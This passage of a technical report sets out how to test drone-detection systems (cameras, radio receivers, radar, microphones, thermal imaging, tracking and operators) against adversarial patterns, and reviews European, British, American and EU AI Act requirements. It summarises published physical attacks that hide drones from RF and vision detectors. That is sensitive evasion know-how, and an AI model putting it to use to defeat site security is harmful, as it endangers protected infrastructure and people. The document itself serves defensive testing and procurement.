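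At each stage, the tester measures the chart and calculates how far each colour has shifted from its original value. CIEDE2000, the colour-difference scale that the decal researchers used for their printer, also works for fading, and their chart has enough colours to show whether some inks fade much faster than others. The tester should wash one of two identical samples before measuring both, since comparing them shows how much of the change is dirt and how much is permanent fading.

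The average colour change doesn't show whether the pattern's contrasts have survived, so the report should also list how the differences between neighbouring colours have changed. The tester can measure the loss of fine detail by photographing printed stripes with the site's camera.

These measurements don't show whether the pattern works, so the tester can apply the measured colour changes to the original design and run a digital trial for each stage of ageing. The tester can then fly three prints: a new one, one from the stage that did best in the digital trial, and the most worn one. The aged control must also fly, because a faded panel may be easier or harder to see against the sky whatever its design. Digital recolouring leaves out gloss, stains and peeling, so the tester should also photograph every aged print from close range and look for an effect before ruling one out.

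A serious attacker could use the same measurements to compute a pattern that works both new and faded. If the threat model includes patterns that stay in place for months, the test should use a pattern computed this way.

### Guarantees for movement and light

Other guarantees define the perturbation set by physical causes instead of pixel changes. For example, the set might contain every picture a camera could take as it turns by up to a certain angle. Such a set has far fewer dimensions, so it can include large pixel changes without also including many impossible images.

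Durand and colleagues calculate how the view of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign, changes when the camera moves. The relation between the old and new positions of each point in the image is

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹.

Here K describes the lens, R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, and n and d give the direction and distance of the flat surface. The software can use this formula to calculate the value of each pixel for any camera position. As the camera turns, one pixel might go from black to white to grey. Plotted against the camera's movement, the pixel's value forms a curve. The software uses a limit on how fast the curve can change to draw straight lines that provably lie above and below it. It then passes these bounds through the neural network to check whether the output could change anywhere in the range of camera movement.

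The method needs a known lens, and it assumes that nothing moves in front of the surface as the view changes. A quadcopter isn't flat, and its arms hide one another as it tilts. But if the camera only rotates and stays in the same place, t is zero and the formula becomes

H = K R K⁻¹.

This case doesn't depend on a flat surface, so it applies to objects of any shape, including drones. It roughly matches a zoom camera turning or shaking on a mast. With the 2-degree lens from the earlier examples, a rotation of 0.01 degrees moves the picture by almost 10 pixels. The table above shows that such a shift can be about 48 times too large for smoothing, but here it is treated as a single small angle.

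So far, Durand and colleagues have applied the method to classifiers, including one that decides whether a runway is visible. They found that this classifier and some of the standard networks they tested were vulnerable to camera movement. Proving the same property for a full detector would take more work, because a detector predicts many boxes and then removes duplicates.

*COMMIT* (2024) addresses movement of the object by applying median smoothing to the three-dimensional boxes that a car's combined sensors draw around the vehicle in front. It gives a lower limit on the overlap between the predicted box and the true one for every rotation or shift of that vehicle within a stated range. A comparable guarantee seems possible for a drone, although a drone can tilt, turn and change direction within a second. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based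 Training* (2026), a paper on robot control, also mentions two methods that obtain guarantees by smoothing over camera movements.

Lighting is harder to describe with a few numbers. A change in overall brightness is simple, but shadows, reflections and coloured light affect each surface differently. Schack and colleagues lit an indoor scene with a coloured lamp and tried to reproduce the result in software, using a small neural network to find the best match. With the patch in view, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the software version. A proof that covered every possible software adjustment of colour would still not have covered the effect of that lamp.

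These guarantees also assume that the object's surface stays the same. They cover many views of a known scene, whereas a patch guarantee covers many possible surfaces in a single view. A guarantee for a printed pattern on a moving drone would have to hold for any design in the region, from any angle in the range, and in any light that occurs at the site. None of the methods described here provides that.

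Certified guarantees could still make physical trials more informative. Once a tester has photographed a drone with a printed pattern, the proof can start from that photograph instead of a clean image. If the verifier showed that the detector finds this drone under every small rotation of the camera, one photograph would cover all the slightly different pictures that a shaking mount could produce. The result would hold only for that print, in that condition and that light, so the tester would have to repeat the proof for worn copies and for each new design.

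## Testing the whole system: radio, radar, sound, thermal imaging and tracking

A printed pattern misleads a detector by changing the colours a camera records. Radar, radio receivers and microphones don't measure colour, and thermal cameras measure heat, so the camera's test results can't be used to judge these other sensors. The risk of a missed intruder also depends on whether the sensors fail together, how a tracking camera moves after a mistake, and what the operator does with an alarm.

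### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | Effect of printed colours | Common failures without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio waves that bounce off the drone | Practically none | Birds, clutter near the ground |
| Radio receiver | Signals that the drone transmits | None | Silent drones, unfamiliar types |
| Microphone | Noise from the rotors | None | Wind, machinery |
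| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | Usually little | A background as warm as the drone |

Radar echoes give a drone's distance and speed. Drones and birds have long been hard to tell apart on counter-drone radars, and *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, lists this as a cause of the radars' many false alarms. Some newer systems therefore analyse micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that spinning rotor blades add to the echo. Dong and colleagues note that these signatures persist at night and in poor visibility.

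A radio receiver analyses how a signal is transmitted rather than its content, according to the Department of Defense. Many systems compare the signal with a library of known drones. NUSTL, a US government laboratory for security technology, suggests in a presentation that buyers ask which drones the library contains.

Microphones pick up the tone of the rotor blades and its multiples. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) cites evidence that strong wind and machine noise overlap with these tones and make detection worse.

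Thermal cameras record the heat surfaces give off. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that attacks designed for visible light change reflected colour, so they are ineffective against thermal sensors.

The methods for testing cameras apply to other sensors better than the results do. Attackable cases, controls and adaptive attacks matter when testing any sensor that uses a learned model, and some radio systems use the same detectors as cameras.

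### A physical attack on radio detectors

These radio systems turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A detector such as YOLO draws a box around each drone transmission. A team at Ben-Gurion University recorded four types of drone in a shielded room for *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* and trained five detectors on the spectrograms. It then computed an interfering signal to hide one type of drone while leaving the others detectable.

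In digital trials, the detectors' average precision for the targeted drone was between 0.90 and 0.98. Random noise of the same power changed it by at most 0.01. The computed signal lowered it to 0.08 or less when the attackers had full knowledge of the detector, and to between 0.33 and 0.64 when they had no access to a detector of the same design.

For the physical trial, a separate transmitter sent the signal while the drone was transmitting normally. The attackers had computed it on substitute models of all five designs, trained on different recordings. The ranges in the table cover all five detectors:

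| Distance to the receiver | Target signals missed, no attack | Target signals missed, attack | Other drones' signals missed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4% to 3.9% | 71.5% to 100% | 2.9% to 6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2% to 5.2% | 90.7% to 100% | 3.7% to 16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3% to 9.6% | 87.5% to 100% | 3.3% to 18.3% |

In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, the detector missed at least 99.5% of the target drone's signals. It still found most signals from the other drones, so a site that checked its receiver by flying its own drone might find nothing wrong.

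A detector that misses 90% of a drone's signals may still catch the drone, because the drone sends many signals and the system may need only a few of them. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all of 50 signals would be 0.5% at a 90% miss rate and 78% at a 99.5% miss rate. Misses in a real attack probably come in runs, so a tester has to count alarms per encounter here too.

The trial took place in an office, with drones switched on at fixed distances but not flying. The targeted drone stayed on one channel, the paper reports physical results for only one drone model, and the researchers trained all the detectors themselves. The physical results also include no control with ordinary noise of the same power. The digital control makes it unlikely that power alone caused the misses, but a site trial should include a physical one.

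None of this shows what would happen to an installed system at several hundred metres. The attack might still work at that range if the drone carried the transmitter, because the transmitter's signal and the drone's own would weaken together with distance. Only outdoor flights could show where the effect ends.

### Radar and sound

No one seems to have published a physical adversarial test of a drone-surveillance radar. The closest digital evidence comes from *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues, 2024), which used 1,752 radar recordings of people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting down. Two classifiers identified the activity correctly in 86% and 89% of test recordings. After small computed changes to the processed radar data, both got every recording wrong.

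Much of the effect carried over between classifiers, as changes computed on one lowered the other's accuracy to about 40%. But an intruder can't edit the data inside a radar and would have to change the echo itself. The study therefore shows that the classifiers are fragile, but not that an outsider could exploit this. *Adversarial attack on automotive radar point cloud classifiers* (2025) likewise tested its attack on recorded measurements, in that case from car radar.

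The classifiers also lost accuracy without an attacker. When Czerkawski's team shifted the start of each recording by a fraction of a second and kept the worst result, accuracy fell to 76% and 77%. It stayed at 85% and 86% under such shifts when the input recorded how often a movement repeats but not its exact timing. Combining this input with adversarial training kept accuracy at about 80% under attack. A radar supplier could try the same change at little cost, although the result would need confirming on drones.

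Gaps in the training data can cause a much larger failure. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) describes a hypothetical security authority that buys a radar with a learned model. The supplier has tuned the model on fixed-wing drones, the only kind the authority has encountered, so the radar seems accurate until someone sends a quadcopter. Testing first with a quadcopter that carries no adversarial pattern would reveal the gap, so nobody would mistakenly blame a pattern for it.

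Published acoustic attacks target a drone's ability to work out its own position from sound. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) uses simulations and real recordings to study how interference from a nearby loudspeaker affects such a drone. In the later published version, *On Adversarial Attacks in Acoustic Localization*, the researchers say that no earlier work had addressed adversarial attacks in the acoustic setting. Their results don't establish whether a loudspeaker could hide a drone from microphones on the ground.

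For ground microphones, false alarms are the more immediate problem. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) treats a drone as a rare event, because operators tolerate very few false alerts during long periods without a drone. A system that makes one decision per second makes 86,400 a day, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about 86 false alerts daily. To reduce them, a site might have to raise the detection threshold until the microphones detect only loud, nearby drones.

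### Thermal cameras and their ordinary misses

Physical attacks have fooled thermal detectors. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) reports success rates above 90% against pedestrian and vehicle detectors, and *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports 92.59% against pedestrian detectors. Neither study tested drones, which usually cover far fewer pixels than people or vehicles and have a different pattern of warm and cool parts. The studies justify testing a site's thermal camera, but they don't predict how it will perform.

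Such a test has to start from a high rate of ordinary misses. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained YOLO detectors on three public sets of thermal drone footage, with no attacker involved. Even the detector with the lowest miss rate on the largest set missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its own detections were false. Another missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false. The table shows how often this second detector missed drones in different conditions:

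| Condition | Drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water in the background | 12% |
| Sky in the background | 22% |
| Urban background | 68% |
| Box smaller than 8 by 8 pixels in area | 71% |
| Box between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels in area | 34% |
| Drone clearly warmer or cooler than its surroundings | 38% |
| Drone at nearly the same temperature as its surroundings | 65% |

The last condition, thermal crossover, applied to more than half of the drones in this set. These conditions overlap, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The detector also missed 69% of drones with boxes larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so a drone can become harder to detect as it approaches. Lenhard and colleagues attribute these misses to the rarity of such drones in the training data, where they made up at most 1% of the examples.

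The camera can cause missed detections. Thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically, and in one sequence the detector lost a drone after an abrupt adjustment, although the drone was still visible. Text on the video image hid some drones and set off false detections elsewhere.

Changing the camera can matter even more. Two cameras filmed the same flights from different viewpoints. A detector trained on the first camera's footage had a mean average precision of 0.46 on the second camera's footage, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on the second. On the first camera's footage, the detector trained on the second scored only slightly lower than the one trained on the first, at 0.61 compared with 0.63. A supplier's thermal results for one camera therefore can't replace a test with the camera used on site.

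A tester who ignores these failures could easily blame an attack for misses it didn't cause. Near dawn or dusk, the contrast between a drone and its background can change within minutes, so the tester should alternate the bare, control and patterned flights quickly and log every contrast adjustment. The control panel must also be made of the same material as the patterned one, because any panel can change how a drone gives off heat.

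Ordinary misses also make the test longer. If the frame-level rates above held for whole encounters, collecting 59 attackable cases would take about 95 encounters with good thermal contrast and about 170 during crossover.

### When two sensors miss the same drone

Suppose the camera misses 30% of drones and the radar misses 10%. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the system misses a drone only when both do. If their failures are independent, the system misses 3% of drones (0.3 × 0.1). If the camera also misses every drone that the radar misses, the system misses 10%.

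If the camera has to confirm the radar, the system detects a drone only when both sensors do. If one sensor detects 70% of drones, the other detects 90%, and their failures are independent, the system detects 63% (0.7 × 0.9), which is worse than either sensor alone.

Between these cases, the share that both sensors miss is

m₁m₂ + c × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and c is the correlation between the misses.

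| How the failures overlap | Both sensors miss | Detected if either can raise the alarm | Detected if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same encounter | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Independent | 3% | 97% | 63% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 5.7% | 94.3% | 65.7% |
| Camera misses everything the radar misses | 10% | 90% | 70% |

Even a weak correlation between sensor failures nearly doubles the number of drones missed by a system that raises an alarm when either sensor detects one. If an adversarial pattern raises the camera's miss rate from 30% to 80% without affecting the radar, and the sensors fail independently, this system still detects 92% of drones. A system that requires both sensors to detect the drone catches 18%. A site can therefore gain more from changing its alarm rule than from buying a more robust detector.

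Camera confirmation is popular because it removes false alarms. If birds set off the radar 40 times a day and the camera dismisses 95% of them, the guards get two false alarms instead of 40. But if the camera only helps to validate alerts, as the FAA describes, the system doesn't have to cancel an alert when the camera fails to find a drone. A site could send the operator every lasting radar track that has no camera match, and drop the alert only when the camera positively identifies a bird. A pattern that made the detector label a drone as a bird would still defeat this rule.

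The 3% figure also assumes that the camera searches the sky by itself. In many systems, the camera turns only where the radar directs it, so it can't find a drone that the radar has missed. These systems miss 10% of drones even if the two sensors share no weaknesses.

Urban settings can also weaken radar and thermal detection at the same time. A low-flying drone in a city is hard to distinguish from radar clutter, and the thermal study found the highest miss rate against urban backgrounds. An attacker can look for such places or try to affect two sensors at once. *MEC-Patch* (2026) studies a single surface computed to mislead both visible-light and infrared detectors, using paired images that include vehicles seen from drones. A visible-light camera and a thermal camera pointed at the same drone therefore don't count as independent safeguards.

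Combining sensors also takes careful calibration and synchronisation, as Dong and colleagues point out. If the radar's estimate of the drone's position is a degree off, a camera with a 2-degree view may have the drone at the edge of its picture or outside it. The tester should measure this error on ordinary flights before blaming a missed confirmation on an attack.

Testing each sensor separately doesn't measure how often the sensors fail together. The tester has to record all of them during the same encounters and count the joint misses. Joint misses are rare, so estimates of their rate are rough. With 5 joint misses in 100 encounters, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, which includes both the rate expected if the sensors fail independently and the worst-case rate. If the alarm decision relies on the sensors failing independently, 100 encounters are too few to establish that they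 do.

### Cameras that follow their target

For a fixed camera, a tester can replay recorded video through a detector, which is called an open-loop trial. The detector's output steers a tracking camera, so an error changes every picture that follows. Recorded video can't reproduce this effect because its views were fixed when it was filmed. Reproducing it requires a closed-loop trial, in which the detector's output controls the camera.

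A zoom camera's narrow view leaves little time to recover from missed detections. At 300 metres, the 2-degree lens covers a strip 10.5 metres wide, and a drone crossing at 15 metres per second gets from the centre to the edge in 0.35 seconds. If the detector misses the drone for about ten frames and the camera stops turning, the drone leaves the view. In an open-loop test of a ten-second video, those ten frames would count as a miss rate of 3%.

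A tracker can keep the camera moving by predicting the drone's path. If it misjudges the speed by 3 metres per second, the drone takes 1.75 seconds to leave the picture, compared with 0.35 seconds if the camera stays still. Processing delays use up this margin. *Evaluation of trackers for Pan-Tilt-Zoom Scenarios* (Tang and Bilodeau, 2017) compared trackers on a virtual camera that could turn and zoom, and found that a tracker needs to be both fast and robust. A defence that adds a fifth of a second per frame could therefore make the system lose a drone it would otherwise have kept in view.

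*Reproducible Evaluation of Pan-Tilt-Zoom Tracking* (Chen, St-Charles and colleagues, 2015) introduced the virtual camera, which repeats the same scene for every tracker and imitates the delays of the motors and software. With a wide, high-resolution recording of the sky, a tester could compare a bare drone, a control and a drone carrying the adversarial pattern before flying them past the real camera. The recording needs enough detail for the zoomed view, or the pattern will be blurred before the test begins.

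*FlyTrap*, a paper by Xie, Fakih and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, shows how misleading open-loop scores can be. The researchers tested drones that follow a person, not cameras that guard a site. Such a drone keeps the tracker's box around the person at a constant size. A patterned umbrella made the tracker draw a smaller box, so the drone flew closer, as if the person had moved away. If the box shrinks to half its proper height, the drone has to halve its distance to the person to restore the box's size.

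The open-loop score was the share of video frames in which the box was small enough, had a high enough confidence score, and lay inside the umbrella, averaged over many thresholds. The closed-loop measure was whether the drone ended up within a stated distance. One version of the attack, unlike the basic one, took the drone's approach into account when computing the pattern.

| Tracker and attack | Open-loop score | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
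|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN-AlexNet, basic | 17.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, basic | 42.0% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, basic | 44.3% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, with approach | 50.8% | 100% | 100% |
| MixFormer, with approach | 78.7% | 100% | 100% |

The open-loop scores for the two SiamRPN-ResNet attacks differ by less than seven percentage points, but only one attack brought the drone close to a collision. Under the basic attack, the tracker stayed locked on one part of the pattern and its box stopped shrinking, whereas the other attack kept shrinking the box as the drone came closer and more detail became visible.

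Some of these closed-loop results are weaker than they look. The researchers used seven starting distances from 6 to 12 metres, so at least one trial began at the 6-metre limit. For safety, they carried the drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. Moving it by hand reproduces the geometry of the feedback, but not the delays and overshoot of real flight.

Xie and colleagues then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. One started 12 metres away and came within 6 metres in three flights. The other two normally follow at about 2 metres and came within half a metre in six and eight flights respectively. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so ten flights give only a rough estimate.

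A site camera may zoom in on an intruder, though it can't fly towards it. If a pattern halved the height of the bounding box and the camera zoomed in to compensate, the view would narrow from 2 degrees to 1, and the crossing drone would reach the edge in about 0.17 seconds instead of 0.35. Whether this happens depends on how the installed software controls the zoom, which an open-loop test of the detector doesn't cover.

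In a closed-loop site trial, the system must control the camera's turning and zooming. After the first error, the camera's views of flights with and without the pattern no longer match, so testers can compare whole encounters but not individual frames. They should record the pointing error, how long the drone stays in view, how often the camera loses it, and how long the system takes to find it again. A second, fixed camera helps show where the drone was when the tracking camera was pointed elsewhere.

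### The operator's decision

An operator may still see a drone that the detector has missed, but not if the camera has already turned away from it.

The operator also has to judge whether a real drone is a threat. CISA, the US agency responsible for infrastructure security, notes in its *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025) that most drone activity is probably harmless, and encourages organisations to set procedures for their security staff. The trial should include those procedures, because an operator who must wait for a clear picture before calling for help will respond later to a patterned drone than one who may act on the radar track.

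The operator's miss rate can change which alarm rule is better. Suppose operators accept 95% of real alerts when false alarms are rare, but only 70% when there are many. The either-sensor system from the earlier example would then detect 68% of drones with overloaded operators, and the system that needs confirmation would detect 60% with attentive ones. If overloaded operators accepted only half of the real alerts, the either-sensor system would detect 49%, fewer than the system that needs confirmation. The site has to measure these acceptance rates with its operators, because a test of the sensors alone can't provide them.

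Operators watch more closely when they know a test drone is coming, so the operator at the screen shouldn't know when it will fly. The flights should take place during ordinary shifts, among the usual false alarms, and include bare drones and controls as well as patterned drones. Air traffic control, the police and a supervisor need to know about the trial so that it doesn't close a runway or trigger an armed response.

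Replaying recorded alerts can provide many more decisions without extra flights, as long as the recordings include the delays and lost views from the closed-loop trial. But 100 decisions by one operator don't show how the night shift would perform, so the tester should include several operators and report the spread between them. Decision time also matters, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second gets 300 metres closer if the operator needs 20 seconds to find it on the screen and confirm the alarm.

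## What present standards, field trials and laws require

No published standard, official trial or law seems to require anyone to fly a drone with an adversarial pattern past a detection system before a site relies on it. Testers using the main European method imitate attackers only in how they fly the drone. The EU's AI Act names adversarial-pattern attacks, but it's unclear which drone detectors the Act covers, and it prescribes no particular test.

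### The European test method

The European Union funded a project called COURAGEOUS to help police forces compare counter-drone products. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the project's method as *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), better known as CWA 18150. It is a workshop agreement, not an official standard. Police forces, research institutes and companies wrote and approved it, and nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law requires it.

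According to Unmanned Airspace's *EU standardisation committee issues draft C-UAS agreement for public comment*, the group analysed 823 drone incidents from around the world. The draft agreement sets out ten scenarios, including an airport, a nuclear power plant, a prison and a stadium. The project tested the method in Greece, Belgium and Spain.

To test a camera, testers fly drones of several sizes in front of single trees, a forest edge and buildings, in rain and fog where possible. They use mirrors or reflectors to produce glare. A falconer brings birds so the testers can see whether the camera follows the bird or the drone.

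CEN has a separate list for systems that use artificial intelligence. It includes commercial and non-commercial drones, approaches from different angles, and drones carrying loads. One test checks whether the system recognises a drone when it reappears after flying behind a building or chimney. Neither list includes a drone with a surface designed to mislead the detector.

The agreement describes artificial intelligence as a trend that is often used only to sell products, and notes that most suppliers give no information about how their systems classify objects. It advises buyers to find out how bad training data would affect missed detections.

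Testers can't answer that question because they treat the system as a black box and evaluate only its outputs. This is a reasonable way to compare competing products. But a pattern computed without access to the detector is usually weaker than one computed with it, so adding one to the current tests would probably understate the risk.

In the agreement, "adversarial testing" means that a red team, a group playing the attacker, tries to get past the defences. The term could easily mislead a buyer, because a supplier could truthfully claim to have passed adversarial testing even if its system had never faced an adversarial pattern. A script sets out each flight. In one example, a multicopter zigzags at an altitude of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, and in another, a fixed-wing drone flies straight at 500 metres and 30 metres per second.

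The method allows testers to deceive the system with a device that generates false "ghost" drones, to see how they affect it. CEN warns that a drone could transmit false information about its model, and that drones shaped like birds are difficult for cameras. The method is open to additions, so a buyer can add a patterned drone as a further scenario.

### What the European measures count

Several of CEN's measures would suit a trial of adversarial patterns. One is the time between a drone entering the monitored area and the system's first track of it, which shows how much warning the guards get. Another is the number of separate tracks the system creates for the same drone. The tester compares the system's output with data from a satellite-positioning logger on the drone, using synchronised clocks. These measures and this comparison would work equally well for a bare drone, a size-matched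 control and a patterned drone.

The false alarm rate is much less useful. CEN defines it as the number of false alarms divided by the total number of alarms, so it depends on how many drones the tester flies. Suppose a system raises 38 correct alarms on a trial day and two false ones for birds. Its false alarm rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%. If the same system guards a power station where one drone appears in a month, it will raise about 60 false alarms and one real one, a rate of 98%. The guards need the number of false alarms per day, which is about two in both cases.

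Some of the performance requirements are impossible to verify. For a nuclear power plant, the system has to detect all drones "with no missed detections". Even 299 independent flights without a miss would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. Several requirements that a tester could check have no values yet. The agreement lists "t.b.d." for the distance at which the system must detect a drone heavier than 15 kilograms and for the maximum speed of the drones it must detect.

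The scoring could also hide a serious weakness. CEN's method converts each measurement into a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores, with weights if the buyer wants them. A system that scored 0.95 in nine equally weighted tests and 0.10 in a tenth test with a patterned drone would average 0.865. A buyer who adds a patterned drone to the method should therefore set a separate pass mark for that test.

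The method would help a tester rule out simpler causes of a miss. Only eight manufacturers in CEN's review stated how accurately their systems track a drone's direction, and the least accurate figure was 5 degrees, which CEN calculates as an error of 87.5 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre. The 2-degree lens in the earlier examples covers a strip only 35 metres wide at that distance, so the drone could be outside the camera's view, whatever pattern was printed on it.

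The project also aimed to validate the method by simulation, but found no usable models of real detection systems because suppliers treat them as proprietary. Instead, it built a simple generic model that left out weather and radio emissions. Such a model can show whether the measures and scores give sensible results, but not how a particular product would respond to a pattern.

Buyers may also struggle to find results for individual products. In CEN's planning template, the box marked "confidential for the involved stakeholders" is already ticked, with a note about possible commercial issues.

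### British and American trials

In Britain, NPSA tests detection systems against its own technical standard. The standard's indicators include how well a system detects a launch, how accurately it tracks a drone and whether it can identify one. None of these concerns deceptive patterns on a drone's surface, although the threat scenarios might include them. NPSA lists products that pass in a catalogue used by security professionals.

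DRONELIFE (2026) describes the current round of evaluations, which take place at a live test site and are free for suppliers. Products must be close to finished or already in use. Suppliers receive a detailed report and may quote excerpts from it to customers. A buyer should ask for the whole report, since a supplier is unlikely to quote the worst results.

Perimeter surveillance has been tested for longer than airspace surveillance. The British government's i-LIDS benchmark uses recorded video to test software that watches for intruders. In one scenario, the software has to raise an alarm when a person enters an empty fenced area. The original footage dates from the 2000s, before researchers had computed patterns to fool neural networks. Good results on it are therefore no evidence that the software can detect a person wearing such a pattern.

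The U.S. Code requires the Federal Aviation Administration to test drone detection and mitigation systems at five airports, including one of the country's ten busiest. Mitigation means stopping or disabling the drone. This provision doesn't require airports to test or install anything.

The FAA planned to evaluate at least ten systems between February 2022 and September 2023, according to its *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. It intended to use the results to develop a plan for certifying, permitting or authorising such systems. FAA slides (2024) confirm that the tests took place at Atlantic City, Syracuse, Huntsville, Rickenbacker and Seattle. The slides describe a fleet of drones and repeated flights, so including a patterned drone would have been fairly easy, but nothing in them suggests that anyone did.

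The public results contain very little information about performance. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that 62% of the detection technologies and 33% of the mitigation technologies completed the programme. These percentages measure completion, so a system that completed the programme could still have missed many drones. The FAA was still analysing performance when the article appeared.

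In April 2025, the FAA extended its trials to sites away from airports, using drones of different sizes in New Jersey, according to The War Zone's *FAA Testing Drone Detection Systems In New Jersey*. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) led further tests at a Florida air base in July 2026. Chen writes in *TSA cUAS Testing Support* that FAA staff attended mainly to learn about the TSA's procedures and methodology. This suggests that the two agencies were still working out how best to test these systems.

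The Government of Canada's *Counter Uncrewed Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Template* provides a red team and includes night testing, but each company sets its own test objectives. Few suppliers would volunteer for a test that might expose a weakness in their detector unless a buyer asked for it.

### When the EU AI Act treats a detector as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the strictest general rules for learned detectors, but most of those rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

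The 2024 text defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introduction adds that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't necessary for it to function. A drone detector at a power station seems to fit this description, because the station can generate electricity without the detector, and a missed drone could damage equipment or injure staff.

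A supplier could object that the detector only warns guards, and that guarding the airspace isn't part of managing the electricity supply. The first objection is weak, because one of the Act's examples is a fire alarm system in a data centre. The second is stronger, because the examples concern hazards in normal operation, not outside attacks. The Act also exempts components used solely for cybersecurity, but a camera that watches for drones protects a physical site.

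Airports are in a different position because the AI Act's critical-infrastructure entry doesn't mention air traffic. The Act instead links aviation to separate laws, including the one on civil aviation security. When the EU writes detailed rules on approving security equipment under that law, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. If a drone detector counts as such equipment, the requirements could apply to airports indirectly through those rules.

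| Installation | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Drone detector protecting a power station | Arguably high-risk, as a safety component in electricity supply |
| Drone detector at an airport | Probably not high-risk under Annex III, but aviation security rules could add similar requirements |
| Detector of people at a border, used by a public authority | High-risk, under the entry on border control |
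| Detector supplied and used only for military, defence or national-security purposes | Outside the Act |

The last exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its owner. A private operator's system might therefore be excluded, but only if it serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. According to the Act's introduction, systems used for law enforcement or public security remain covered. A product sold to both armies and power companies therefore stays within the Act, although it may not be high-risk.

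The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends partly on the supplier's instructions and sales material. The same software might be high-risk if sold to protect power stations but not if sold for general video monitoring. A site that later uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's legal duties. A supplier can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment.

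None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. The first date is the relevant one for a power station's detector. Under the 2024 text, systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for systems used by public authorities. A site that buys a detector in 2026 may therefore never get the protection the Act gives later buyers.

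### What Article 15 would demand

If a detector is high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through a backup system. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks and lists several kinds, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A printed pattern that makes a detector miss a drone fits that description well.

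The supplier must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, and these measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The wording sets no maximum attack success rate, and a supplier could argue that digital trials are enough, or that the camera's weakness is acceptable because a radar can raise the alarm alone. The second argument would be right for some sites.

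Other articles make the duty more specific. Article 9 requires suppliers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the supplier has tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. A buyer could therefore see from the instructions whether the supplier had tested the system against adversarial patterns.

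However, the Act generally lets suppliers of critical-infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without involving an independent body. A supplier that tested its detector against a weak attack might not realize it, and nobody else would necessarily check before the system was sold. Market authorities can investigate later, but the detector may already be in use at a site by then.

### Advice on testing neural networks

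Technical guidance for suppliers and testers is voluntary unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. The guidance most closely related to testing is ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, describes statistical, formal and empirical methods. In these terms, repeated trials with a pattern are mainly empirical, and an upper bound on the success rate is statistical.

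The second part, from 2023, is a standard for formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a network. The user has to state which inputs the proof covers. A buyer should ask for a description of those inputs as well as the certificate, since a proof limited to faint pixel changes wouldn't cover a printed pattern.

The US standards institute NIST published its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies an attack by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and uses the term "evasion" for attacks that alter a trained model's input. It also covers physical versions, such as stickers on road signs. The taxonomy is useful for writing a threat model because it gives the buyer and the tester shared terms. It doesn't specify flights, distances or pass marks, and US law doesn't require a site to use it.

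EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published more detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions a model will operate in and show that it works reliably in them. For a drone detector, those conditions would include distance, light, weather and the types of drone expected. But the guidance is for aviation products that need the agency's approval, such as aircraft equipment. A site's operator could apply its methods to a ground camera, but can't assume that the supplier has followed them.

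### Plans and lists of approved equipment

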